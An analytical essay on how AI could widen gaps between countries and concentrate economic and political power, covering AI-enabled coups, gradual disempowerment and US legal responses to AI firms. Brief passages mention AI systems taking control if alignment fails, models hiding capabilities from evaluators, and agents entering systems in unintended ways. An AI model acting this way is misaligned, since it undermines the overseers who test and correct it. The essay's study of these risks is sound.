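*AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) models economies in which well-prepared countries adopt AI first and the others follow, so the divergence is temporary but may last a long time. Historical data in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026) give some idea of how long. The data cover 1,097 five-year changes in countries' positions relative to the United States. Countries in the lowest of four groups take about 16 years on average to leave it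 when grouped by capital per worker, but 44 years when grouped by productivity, meaning how much a country produces from given amounts of labour and capital.

Buying machines is evidently easier than learning to use them well. Early tractors in Africa often stood idle because farmers lacked fuel, credit and repair shops. The spread of digital technology didn't obviously help the least productive countries either. Before 1995, 13% of them moved up to a more productive group in each five-year period. Since then 9% have, although the difference could be due to chance.

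Imam and Temple then ask how AI might change the 44-year average. It falls to 29 years if AI makes moving up easier for every country, but rises to 59 if AI mainly helps countries that already have an educated workforce. They offer these figures as illustrations of different patterns of adoption, not as forecasts.

### If one country grew by 20% a year

All these estimates assume that AI adds to growth gradually. A much larger gap could open if AGI let one country grow far faster than the rest. Suppose that a country with 25% of world output, about the American share, grows by 20% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. Its share after t years is

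share = 1 / (1 + 3 × (1.03/1.20)^t)

The leader's share of world output passes half in about seven years and 90% in about 22. By then the rest of the world has almost doubled its output, so it has become poorer only in relative terms. The result depends heavily on how much of the leader's growth spreads to other countries.

| Annual growth in the rest of the world | Leader passes 50% | Leader passes 90% |
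|---|---|---|
| 3% | after 7 years | after 22 years |
| 10% | after 13 years | after 38 years |
| 15% | after 26 years | after 77 years |
| 20% | never | never |

After 22 years of 20% growth, the leader would produce 55 times as much as at the start. Its population could supply hardly any of the extra labour, so robots would have to do most of the physical work, including building more robots. The world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion, or 3.4 times annual output. If the leader needed the same ratio, it would have to invest 68% of its output every year to expand by 20%, and replacing worn-out equipment would bring the total to roughly 90–110%. The leader therefore couldn't grow by 20% a year unless AI got much more output from each machine or made machines much cheaper. Forethought estimates that physical capital could double in about a year after AGI, which would be more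 than fast enough.

Energy could be a tighter limit. If energy efficiency did not improve, the leader would need 55 times as much energy. If efficiency doubled every ten years, the leader would still need 12 times as much. A new American power station typically waits five years for a grid connection, and the leader's economy would grow 2.5-fold in that time.

The leader would also depend on other countries' materials and equipment, such as the rare earths that China refines and the lithography machines that the Dutch company ASML makes. If robots became abundant while copper or gallium stayed scarce, the prices of these metals would rise relative to the price of robots. Countries that sell them could then earn a larger share of world income than the calculation suggests, because it values each country's output at fixed prices.

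Forethought considers how far such a lead could go if growth accelerates because AI turns output into more labour, which produces more output. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones. A country or alliance with more than half of world output could outgrow everyone else combined, but a country with a quarter could not, because the others could trade among themselves and grow faster as a group. Britain's share of world output increased about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The American share is already 25%, so it can't rise eightfold, but an eightfold increase in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, would bring it to about 73%.

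Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips alone. The essay argues that a leader might accept this cost, or separate from the others gradually, if it expected to recover quickly. Copying is a more serious obstacle to widening the gap, because countries that are behind can imitate what the leader had to invent. This is partly how Japan and China caught up so much in the twentieth century. To stop them, the leader's government would have to prevent its own companies from selling AI services, robots and chips abroad. Forethought thinks an alliance of the United States and friendly countries might block such sales to authoritarian countries, or a small group might block them after seizing power. Otherwise, Forethought expects technology to spread widely, though it is very uncertain.

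A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks would stop once AI did the research, because no human employee would know the secrets. This is plausible for algorithms, but a rival could still learn how a robot works by buying one and taking it apart.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, simulated a leader and a follower 4,000 times under widely varying assumptions. The follower tended to catch up in about a fifth of the runs. In half of the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires it to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower's each year. Of these extreme cases, 96% included an intelligence explosion. These fractions are not estimates of how likely each outcome is, because they depend on the range of assumptions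 Sytsma chose to test. The model also assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly.

The simulations are more useful for comparing responses. In one set, restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure begin once its income is five times the follower's. Strong restrictions prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of cases with one. A follower could impose such restrictions only if it controlled something the leader needed, as the Netherlands does through ASML. Smaller countries could lose this leverage if the leader learned to make the equipment itself.

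Growth on Earth must eventually slow, and other countries could then catch up. Forethought warns that the leading country might make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space first. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever collected the rest would have far more energy than everyone else.

### Three futures for the Global South

Inequality between countries can fall while inequality within them rises. This is because inequality between countries is measured by comparing average incomes, which can rise even if only a few people earn more. In a hypothetical poor country, the top tenth earn $23,000 a year and everyone else earns $3,000, so the average is $5,000. AI then raises the top tenth's income to $73,000 and leaves the rest unchanged, which doubles the average to $10,000. Over the same period, the average in a rich country rises from $60,000 to $90,000.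 The rich country's average was 12 times the poor country's and is now 9 times, although nine out of ten people in the poor country have gained nothing.

Lechuga López and Lara's "invisibility hypothesis" describes how the gap could widen. They expect AI systems to make more of the decisions about credit, insurance, contracts and public spending. These systems need records they can check. A salaried employee with a bank account has them, but a street trader who deals in cash may not. If an AI system refuses the trader a loan for lack of records, the trader does less business and builds fewer records, which makes the next refusal more likely. This could happen long before a machine could do the trader's job.

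Lechuga López and Lara set out three possible futures:

- In the best, location stops mattering. A person in a remote village can get the same medical advice, teaching and expert help as someone in a rich city, and AI also helps to make governments less corrupt.
- In the worst, the AI economy no longer needs most people in the Global South as workers or customers. Past empires exploited people because they needed their labour. In this future, rich countries might want only land and minerals, and could extract them with little local help.
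- In the middle one, which they consider most plausible, AI makes people and companies with good access richer. Informal work continues but loses touch with the systems that provide credit and insurance, and inequality grows without any sudden break.

In all but the best case, elites in poor countries would probably stay connected to the AI economy. Fan and Nguyen found a very high concentration of AI use in developing countries, which fits the middle future, but this measures who uses AI, not who earns income from it. The hypothesis is largely untested. It would be wrong if AI lenders judged traders from other evidence, such as mobile phone payments, and lent to more of them than banks do now.

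### What could narrow the gap

AI may help poor countries most where they lack expertise. A clinic without a specialist gains more from good medical advice than a hospital with twenty specialists. In the Indian state of Kerala, fishermen benefited in a similar way from mobile phones, which they used to compare prices at different markets before deciding where to land their catch. In Kenya, the M-Pesa service let people save, borrow and send money by phone without a bank branch nearby. In both cases a cheap technology removed a specific obstacle, and the country didn't need to be a leading producer of it to benefit. But a diagnosis is of little use if the clinic has no medicine, so some of AI's benefits will have to wait for other investment.

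Chinese open-weight models make it harder for American companies or officials to cut a country off from AI. They trail the best closed models but are good enough for many ordinary tasks. Cerutti and colleagues see the low cost of a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a sign that countries with fewer advanced chips might still catch up. Users still need electricity and chips, or money to rent computing power. A country that relies on these models also depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish them.

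Trade can spread the gains further. Countries that import AI-intensive services may benefit from lower prices, and those that supply the AI industry may get more orders, according to a study that The Asset describes. But a country whose exports compete with AI could lose from being open to trade.

Rich countries also have more jobs that AI could take over. But Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that many of the people most worried about an AI underclass may be among the best protected from it. Americans could benefit even if AI took many of their jobs, because their government can tax the AI companies, while a government elsewhere may have little to tax.

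The IMF's modelling treats exposure to AI mainly as an opportunity, because exposed work is where AI raises productivity. The effect on inequality within rich countries is less clear. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025) uses household data and a model of which tasks AI can do to compare the common prediction that AI will widen inequality with the prediction that it will narrow it by disrupting mainly high-income jobs. The paper concludes that each prediction describes a different channel through which AI affects the economy. If AI cut the pay of British lawyers, for example, the gap between their wages and those of workers in Mali would narrow. But if the savings went to British shareholders, the gap between the two countries' average incomes could keep growing.

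## How economic control could become political control

Governments could tax the owners of AI and share the money widely, but they will probably do so only if people who own no AI still have some political power. People could lose that power slowly, as AI companies buy influence and governments come to need their citizens less, or suddenly, if a small group used AI to take over a government.

### Money buys influence, and influence protects money

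In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, warns of a "Medici vicious circle", in which firms use money to gain political power, then use that power to make money. The Medici were bankers who came to rule Renaissance Florence. Zingales argues that firms with more market power are more able to gain political power and also have more need of it.

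ProMarket, a blog that Zingales helps to edit, explains why competition weakens this circle. A small firm gets only a small share of the benefit when it lobbies for a rule that helps its whole industry, and it has little spare profit to spend on lobbying. Suppose a rule would be worth $1 billion to an industry and a successful campaign for it would cost $50 million. In an industry of 100 equal firms, each would gain $10 million, so no firm would pay for the campaign alone. With only four equal firms, each would gain $250 million and could profitably pay for the whole campaign.

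Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, so each has a strong incentive to lobby. They also have the money to do so. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the first half of 2026 was roughly $1.6 billion, though this was only about a tenth of its revenue.

A vicious circle doesn't have to spiral out of control. If firms spend a fraction s of any extra profit on politics, and each dollar they spend brings in g dollars of further profit, then

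total extra profit = initial extra profit / (1 − sg)

as long as sg is less than 1. With s = 10% and g = 5, an initial gain of $1 billion eventually becomes $2 billion. If g were 12, each round of gains would be larger than the last, and they would keep growing until something else stopped them.

The profit from a dollar of lobbying depends largely on institutions outside the market. A CFA Institute (2018) summary of Zingales's article mentions six such factors, including the condition of the media market, the independence of prosecutors and judges, and campaign finance law.

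Governments can also dominate companies. AIER, an American research institute that favours free markets, replied to Zingales that a government can effectively control a corporation without owning it. In June 2026, the American government forced Anthropic to take its two best models offline, but in September it let the AI industry supervise itself. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a White House lunch at which President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives the reports or can punish violations. Days before the lunch, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed the websites of two federal agencies.

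This outcome suited the companies, but that is weak evidence that their money caused it. An administration that wants the United States to dominate AI has its own reasons to regulate American developers lightly.

The tobacco industry is a clearer example. It spent decades using its wealth to influence both government policy and public attitudes (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025, *Gradual Disempowerment*). Many governments eventually restricted smoking, so the industry's influence delayed regulation but didn't prevent it.

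Voters might be slower to object to AI companies if those companies are making them richer. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar describes a future in which the candidate who offers people the best material benefits wins, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy, choose what to invest in and influence what people believe. Elections would continue, but many of the most important decisions would no longer depend on them.

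### When a government no longer needs its citizens

Elections are only one reason governments serve their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think governments' practical dependence on people may matter even more. States needed educated workers and motivated soldiers to compete economically and fight wars, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, the same needs led autocratic governments to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped bring about democracy two generations later.

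| What the government needs | What people can do about it | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Demand a say in return, or avoid paying | Most revenue could come from AI profits |
| Workers | Strike or emigrate | The economy could run with far fewer people |
| Soldiers and police | Refuse orders, or stand aside during an uprising | Machines could do much of the work and obey |
| Officials | Delay, leak or use their discretion | AI could carry out policy exactly as instructed |

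A government could stop depending on workers' taxes without losing enough revenue to alarm officials watching the budget. Suppose it taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 25%. When workers receive 60% of national income, the government collects 28% of national income, and workers pay almost two-thirds of that. If workers' share falls to 10%, the government still collects 25.5% of national income, but workers pay only 12% of that revenue.

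Sharing out the profits from AI would protect people's incomes but could further weaken their political position. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens have leverage over a government that depends on their taxes. If citizens depend on government payments instead, the government has leverage over them, and someone who relies on a monthly payment from the state may hesitate to join a protest against it.

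This could happen without anyone planning it, because a country that kept people in its army and ministries might fall behind one that replaced them with AI. AI officials would also be cheaper and would be unlikely to form a rival faction or resign on principle. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have little influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs. They think either could happen while the economy appeared to be thriving.

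Political power does not always depend on economic usefulness. Retired people do little paid work, but governments in most democracies are wary of cutting their pensions because so many of them vote. This influence depends partly on people who do work. Most workers have a reason to support pensions because they expect to retire one day, and retired people's votes count only because officials and soldiers accept the results of elections. If AI replaced nearly everyone's work, including that of officials and soldiers, both protections would be weaker.

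The process might also stop partway. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted. Mass unemployment could cause enough unrest, or a large enough swing at an election, to interrupt it. Such pressure is most likely to work early, while the government still needs people's cooperation.

### What oil wealth did to governments

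In the essay series *The intelligence curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with oil and other natural resources. Some resource-rich countries have done worse at raising ordinary people's living standards than countries with more varied economies. A government funded by oil gains less from educating its people, so it has less reason to pay for schools. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies with AI that replaces workers would face the same incentives and stop investing in people altogether.

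Political scientists call a country that lives mainly on such income a rentier state. Kulveit and colleagues say its government can ignore its citizens because people who pay little tax take less interest in politics, and because the government can use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal.

Researchers disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that they did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen later argued that oil began to harm democracy only around the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and kept much more of the income.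 If that is right, the political effect of a resource depends on whether the government controls the money from it.

Norway has a lot of oil and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. It had been a parliamentary democracy for generations when companies found oil there in 1969. The government puts its oil income into a national investment fund and spends only a small part of the fund each year. A reader who commented on *The intelligence curse* rightly objected that comparing Norway with the Congo can't show that good institutions prevent the curse, because the two countries differ in too many other ways. Norway shows that a strong democracy can survive a large windfall, but it is a weak test of what AI might do, because its government never stopped needing its people. Most Norwegians work outside the oil industry, and their taxes still pay for most public spending.

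The Gulf monarchies are closer to the future that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Millions of foreign workers there build roads and staff hospitals but have no vote, so rulers depend less on their own citizens' work. Citizens have little political power, but many receive generous benefits. This suggests that losing political influence doesn't always make people poor, and that Drago and Laine may be too pessimistic about living standards. The foreign workers, who have neither wealth nor influence, do much worse.

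A government can also come to depend on one industry long before that industry dominates the economy. By 1900, nitrate and iodine provided half of the Chilean government's revenue but only 14% of the country's output. If AI companies paid a similar share of taxes, a government might start to protect them while most citizens still had jobs.

AI differs from oil in ways that could make it more dangerous. Oil revenue can replace taxes, but it can't replace soldiers, police or officials, so even an oil-rich ruler needs the loyalty of many people. AI could replace those people too. Oil prices also fall from time to time, and a government that runs short of money may have to make concessions in return for new taxes. With AI, citizens might never get that opportunity.

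AI has other advantages over oil. An oil boom often harms a country's other exporters by raising its exchange rate and wages, whereas AI can make other industries more productive. AI companies are also mostly private, so a government has to tax them, and they may threaten to invest elsewhere. The comparison with oil therefore fits best if the government takes over the leading AI companies. If it doesn't, the companies may gain power over the government.

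### The comparison with colonialism

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, an essay by the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), considers a much worse outcome than life in an oil state. Carvalho calls it a tail risk, meaning that it may be unlikely but would be catastrophic. In Carvalho's view, the closest precedent is colonialism, which brought indigenous societies both cultural alienation and technological disruption. Japan's samurai are a less extreme example. They were probably the most skilled swordsmen in the world, but conscripted peasants with modern rifles could defeat them, and their status and traditions soon disappeared.

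Carvalho describes three processes that could turn economic control into political control. In the first, governments desperate for growth and afraid of their rivals exempt AI companies from many ordinary rules. The companies absorb a growing share of the economy, including energy and logistics, and become part of the security state. They could then cut off a foreign country's access to AI, which would affect that country much as a national strike would.

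The second process is the breakdown of mutual dependence between rich and poor. Once the elite no longer needed an educated workforce, they would have a reason to undo reforms such as public education, and little reason to pay everybody a basic income. Carvalho notes that this could happen even if AI companies had little protection from competition. Lower AI prices would not restore workers' bargaining power.

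In the third process, people stop learning skills because they expect AI to outdo them, and human productivity collapses. Carvalho therefore thinks the economy might shrink instead of booming. This process is the most speculative of the three, since an economy with capable enough AI and robots could keep growing even if people's skills declined.

The colonial comparison shows how quickly people can lose bargaining power when somebody else controls a much better technology. It is imperfect because colonisers came from outside, often wanted the land, and brought diseases that killed a large part of many indigenous populations. Colonised people also generally had no vote in the governments that ruled them, while citizens of the countries that build advanced AI have votes and legal rights, and some have friends and relatives in government and at AI companies. The comparison fits other countries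 better, because their people depend on decisions made in the United States and China but have no vote there.

In Carvalho's more encouraging account, the Industrial Revolution destroyed traditional ways of life and led to widespread unrest, and governments built welfare states to prevent socialist revolutions. The elite shared their wealth partly because they were afraid. Whether fear could make them share it again depends on how well a government could suppress unrest. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI surveillance would let a government predict protests and stop them before they had any effect.

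### Seizing power with fewer helpers

Wealthy companies and rentier governments would take years to weaken democracy. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider in *AI-Enabled Coups* how a small group, or even one person, might seize a state quickly. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to attempt this.

Anyone who tries to take power illegally today needs the help of many others, some of whom may refuse. In 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. A third official carried out the order, but public outcry helped end Nixon's presidency the following year. Soldiers have also often refused to take part in coups.

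AI could remove this check if it replaced those people and obeyed only one person. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030, the largest AI company might have enough chips to perform about 10^23 operations per second. A human brain performs the equivalent of between 10^13 and 10^17. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of a human-level worker. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain does. Even 1 million workers is more than seven times the peak workforce of the Manhattan Project.

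AI could become loyal to a leader without anyone planning a coup. A head of government can legitimately give many orders, and it is hard to specify in advance what AI should do when an order may be illegal or when two authorities disagree about the law. During a war or a natural disaster, officials might introduce AI quickly, before settling these questions. Davidson and colleagues think that the people involved would probably want much less than total control at first, and might take more only when they noticed that nobody could stop them.

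The Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic, which Stead and Hobbs call a "warning shot", was an early sign of how a government might press a developer to loosen its limits on military AI. Like an official, the company could refuse, but the government could punish it and look for a more compliant supplier.

Competition between several AI companies reduces the danger, because other institutions can then use AI about as good as the plotters'. Davidson and colleagues consider the risk much higher with a single leading project, but still serious with several. Competition between developers would not help much if one person controlled all the AI the army used, whichever company had made it.

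Most of this is still some way off. It requires AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as strategy and persuasion, and much of it also requires armies and ministries to rely heavily on such systems. AI has recently proved famous theorems, but it is much less reliable at open-ended work, which is most of what senior officials do. Yet if a coup of this kind succeeded, it could be unusually hard to reverse. Past dictators had to keep their supporters happy, but a ruler with advanced AI could eventually replace even supporters with it, and a general strike would have little effect if the economy ran without human workers.

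### An estimate of 23%

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post from Forethought's newsletter, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and people solve alignment. This is one author's view. Someone who put the chance of superintelligence this century at 80%, and the chance of solving alignment in that case at 50%, would get an overall figure of about 9% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23). That figure excludes cases where alignment fails, in which AI systems themselves might take control.

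The author reached this estimate by combining gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were also gut estimates, and gives wide ranges. Small changes in such inputs can make a large difference to the result. If an outcome requires three steps and each has a 50% chance, the outcome has a 12.5% chance. At 40% per step, that falls to 6.4%, and at 60% it rises to 21.6%.

Routes led by the head of an AI company account for about 8 percentage points of the 23% risk, or roughly a third. More than half of the risk involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. In the other, the head of a democratic government joins forces with a leading AI company.

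Heads of government account for so much of the risk because they already command the forces that could stop everyone else. A company would have to get past its own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to intervene. Chicago Booth's *The Market Power of ‘Superstar’ Companies Is Growing* includes Zingales's remark that large corporations lacked only the powers to wage war and detain people. Those powers matter most in a confrontation with the state. The June order against Anthropic showed how strong the American government's position is.

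An autocrat also has fewer courts, legislators and journalists to overcome. In a democracy, a president could supply the legal authority that an AI company lacks, and the company could supply the AI. The 8 points for company leaders could be too low if one company's AI became so much better than everyone else's that the government depended on it for defence.

### What could keep power spread out

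Rival AI companies limit one another's political influence when their interests conflict. For example, a company that develops open-weight models and one that sells access to a closed model are likely to lobby for different rules on publishing weights. But all AI companies would benefit from low taxes on AI and light regulation of automation. Competition therefore protects the public much less in disputes between AI companies and workers than in disputes among the companies.

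The state's coercive power is the strongest check on companies, but it is also why heads of government account for so much of the 23%. A government strong enough to restrain any AI company could take one over and use its AI against political opponents. Giving the government more control over AI would therefore lower the risk from companies but raise the risk from the executive, unless courts and legislatures could limit how the executive used that control.

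*How to Contain the Oligarchs* (Lingelbach and Rodríguez Guerra, 2026) argues that rule by the rich is not inevitable, because democracies from ancient Greece to New Deal America found ways to contain oligarchs. However, the citizens of those democracies were also their workers and soldiers, so these examples are a better guide to the next few years than to a world where AI does nearly everything. American workers still receive about half of national income, and every army still depends on people, so voters who want new protections have leverage now.

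Wealthy and powerful people are also divided among themselves. The owners of chips, the developers that rent them, generals, judges and regional politicians would all lose if one person took complete control. Even billionaires depend on courts to keep their property safe. The commenter who doubted the example of Norway also questioned whether a handful of actors would stay evenly matched for long. If one pulled far ahead, the others might decide it was safer to join them than to resist.

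Davidson and colleagues argue that even the most powerful leaders should want protection against coups, because they could easily be the victims. They point out that George Washington and most later American presidents chose not to seek a third term, although no law barred one until 1951. A president who refuses AI that obeys only the president also denies it to every successor, including the president's enemies. This is a reason to agree on limits early, while no one knows who will be ahead.

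## Whether law can hold the owners of AI to account

The law can restrain a powerful company or official only if somebody can enforce it. A rule must already cover what they did, and an outsider must find out about it and understand the evidence well enough to prove it. A court must be free to rule against them, and the penalty must outweigh what they gained.

Concentrated control of AI could weaken all of these. AI can change more in a few months than legislatures can respond to in a year. Developers hold most of the evidence about their own models and can outbid governments for experts. Courts tend to defer to the executive on national security, which now covers much of AI policy. Developers also have much more money than regulators. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, wants to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, according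 to S&P Global (2026). At its October rate, Anthropic takes in that much in less than a day and a half.

Law has to restrain governments as well as companies, because officials who control access to AI can favour some owners over others.

### The legal basis of the June order

In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two best models with an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department often sends such letters to chip companies, but those letters cover particular customers in China rather than all foreigners.

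Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. The department didn't explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models would help. It also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

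It is also doubtful that anyone had exported anything. Fable's users receive its answers, not its weights. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if somebody "releases" the technology. The bureau said in 2016 that potential access is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

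The department could reply that access to a model lets people copy it. In distillation, a competitor asks a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. The essay compares distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules on foreigners inside the United States exclude finished programs. If such laborious copying doesn't count as a release, distillation probably shouldn't either.

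The department had a stronger legal case regarding Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom handle the weights directly. Other laws would have been no more useful to it. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The emergency powers behind most American sanctions don't cover "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

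These are good arguments under the rules as they stood in June, but they offer less protection in the future because the department writes the export rules and could define access to a model as an export.

### Who could have challenged the order

Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) doubted that the order would survive if Anthropic challenged it in court. Anthropic negotiated instead, and the department lifted the controls after 18 days. Negotiating made sense for a company losing sales every day, but it meant the government never had to defend its reading of the law against Anthropic in court.

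Legion LegalTech, a legal software company and Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that it had built its platform around Fable 5 and had a contractual right to it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The department lifted the controls a week later. American courts usually dismiss a case once there is nothing left to put right, although they can make an exception for short-lived measures that the government is likely to repeat.

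Even a company that got past this hurdle would have few grounds for a challenge. People normally challenge arbitrary decisions by federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the 2018 export law exempts export controls from it. A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that the department had put on an export blacklist, made the second argument and lost in a federal appeals court in 2022. The June order could therefore have survived a court challenge even if its legal basis was weak.

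Checks inside the government were also weak. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a congressional committee in July that no other department had reviewed the letter and that the law didn't require it. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary licence applications. Kessler declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models, but said the decision rested on an assessment of the risks. But Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

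Members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said officials were increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies, without rules that applied equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Accounts differ on how the order ended. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* lists it as revoked on 30 June, while S&P Global describes it as partially reversed.

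A law could let an urgent government order take effect at once and then expire unless the government justified it to a judge, who could read the secret evidence in private. Officials could then act within hours, as they sometimes need to, without publishing details of a security flaw that could help attackers.

### A voluntary framework that nobody can read

President Trump's executive order of 2 June appeared to rule out this kind of control. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), when developers volunteer a model for early review, they and officials together choose the trusted partners who receive it first. The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decides which models qualify.

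Under the executive order, "nothing in this section" authorises mandatory licensing, but this doesn't remove powers the government already had under other laws, including the export powers it used against Anthropic. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not sue merely because officials had broken the order's terms.

Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they didn't follow the order's procedure. OpenAI had already accepted an informal request to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the voluntary arrangements could become mandatory in practice.

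The administration finished the framework in August and decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that only a handful of companies were present when officials explained it. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, but one person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Open-weight models appear to be exempt. Their developers would avoid a review, but some fear that customers will prefer government-approved models.

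Keeping the tests secret may be justified, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass or to hide what it can do. But that doesn't justify hiding the list of trusted partners. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, argues that this work belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

### The practical limits on a president

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that the real limits on American presidents have always been practical, and that a government with enough AI of its own could remove them without any change in the law. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's national security division, thinks this would not require AGI or superintelligence.

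The United States has thousands of criminal statutes and millions of regulations, and prosecutors have to choose which violations to pursue. Legislators set harsh penalties assuming that prosecutors will ignore most minor offences. If AI could detect every expired visa and permit violation, a president could enforce these laws in every case, and might even claim a constitutional duty to do so. The total punishment would be much greater than Congress intended.

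Emergency powers used to be limited because emergencies ended. Rozenshtein expects AI-enabled attacks to create a constant threat, and courts usually defer to presidents who invoke national security. More than 40 national emergencies are already in force. Military AI could also act too fast for anyone to intervene. In one of his scenarios, an American system detects an intrusion into the electricity grid and disables foreign air defences within three minutes. The president learns of it at breakfast, and congressional leaders find out later. Officials may be unable to explain why the system acted, and secrecy rules stop outsiders from investigating.

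Rozenshtein gives most weight to the president's control over officials. The federal government has about 400 agencies and nearly 3 million employees, too many for one person to supervise. Presidents have had time for perhaps 20 or 30 important issues and left the rest to others. An AI trained on a president's speeches and orders could check whether every memo agrees with the president's views, and could supply an "opinion" on a wetlands permit the president had never heard of.

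In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them resignation terms. The department later used AI to judge whether the employees' work was essential. Meta could not have refused the department access to Llama 2, because the model's weights are public.

The argument about perfect enforcement is the weakest, because punishing an offence takes more than detecting it. If AI flagged a million violations a year and was right 99% of the time, it would still flag 10,000 innocent people. If everyone flagged demanded a hearing and a judge could hold 700 a year, the government would need more than 1,400 judges. Hearings would still slow a president down, unless the government automated them too or imposed fines without them.

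A president's use of AI to control officials is harder for the law to check, because it requires no new legal power and courts rarely see internal memos. Congress could require agencies to get its approval before using the most capable systems, but a president could veto that law or interpret it narrowly. Rozenshtein also suggests building AI that refuses illegal orders, but orders of disputed legality would still be a problem. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (2026), O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter expect AI to enter the federal workforce eventually, whoever is president.

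### What the companies promised in September

The commitment that Trump and AI executives signed on 29 September is called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies that joined it were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, as Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports. It asks each company to take four steps:

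- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment through "robust internal controls"
- give a team enough authority to stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work
- set up a committee of its board to review the auditors' reports

None of these is enforceable as it stands. Görgen notes that House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement but didn't say what they would be. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people might watch over the industry. The agreement's text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

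Existing law might indirectly give the promises some force. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that deceives its customers, and it has often treated a broken public promise about privacy as deception. Investors can sue a company that misleads them when it sells shares. Both routes would require proof that the company had misled somebody, which is difficult when the promise uses a word as vague as "robust". Trump said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with misuse of AI, but he did not mention the commission.

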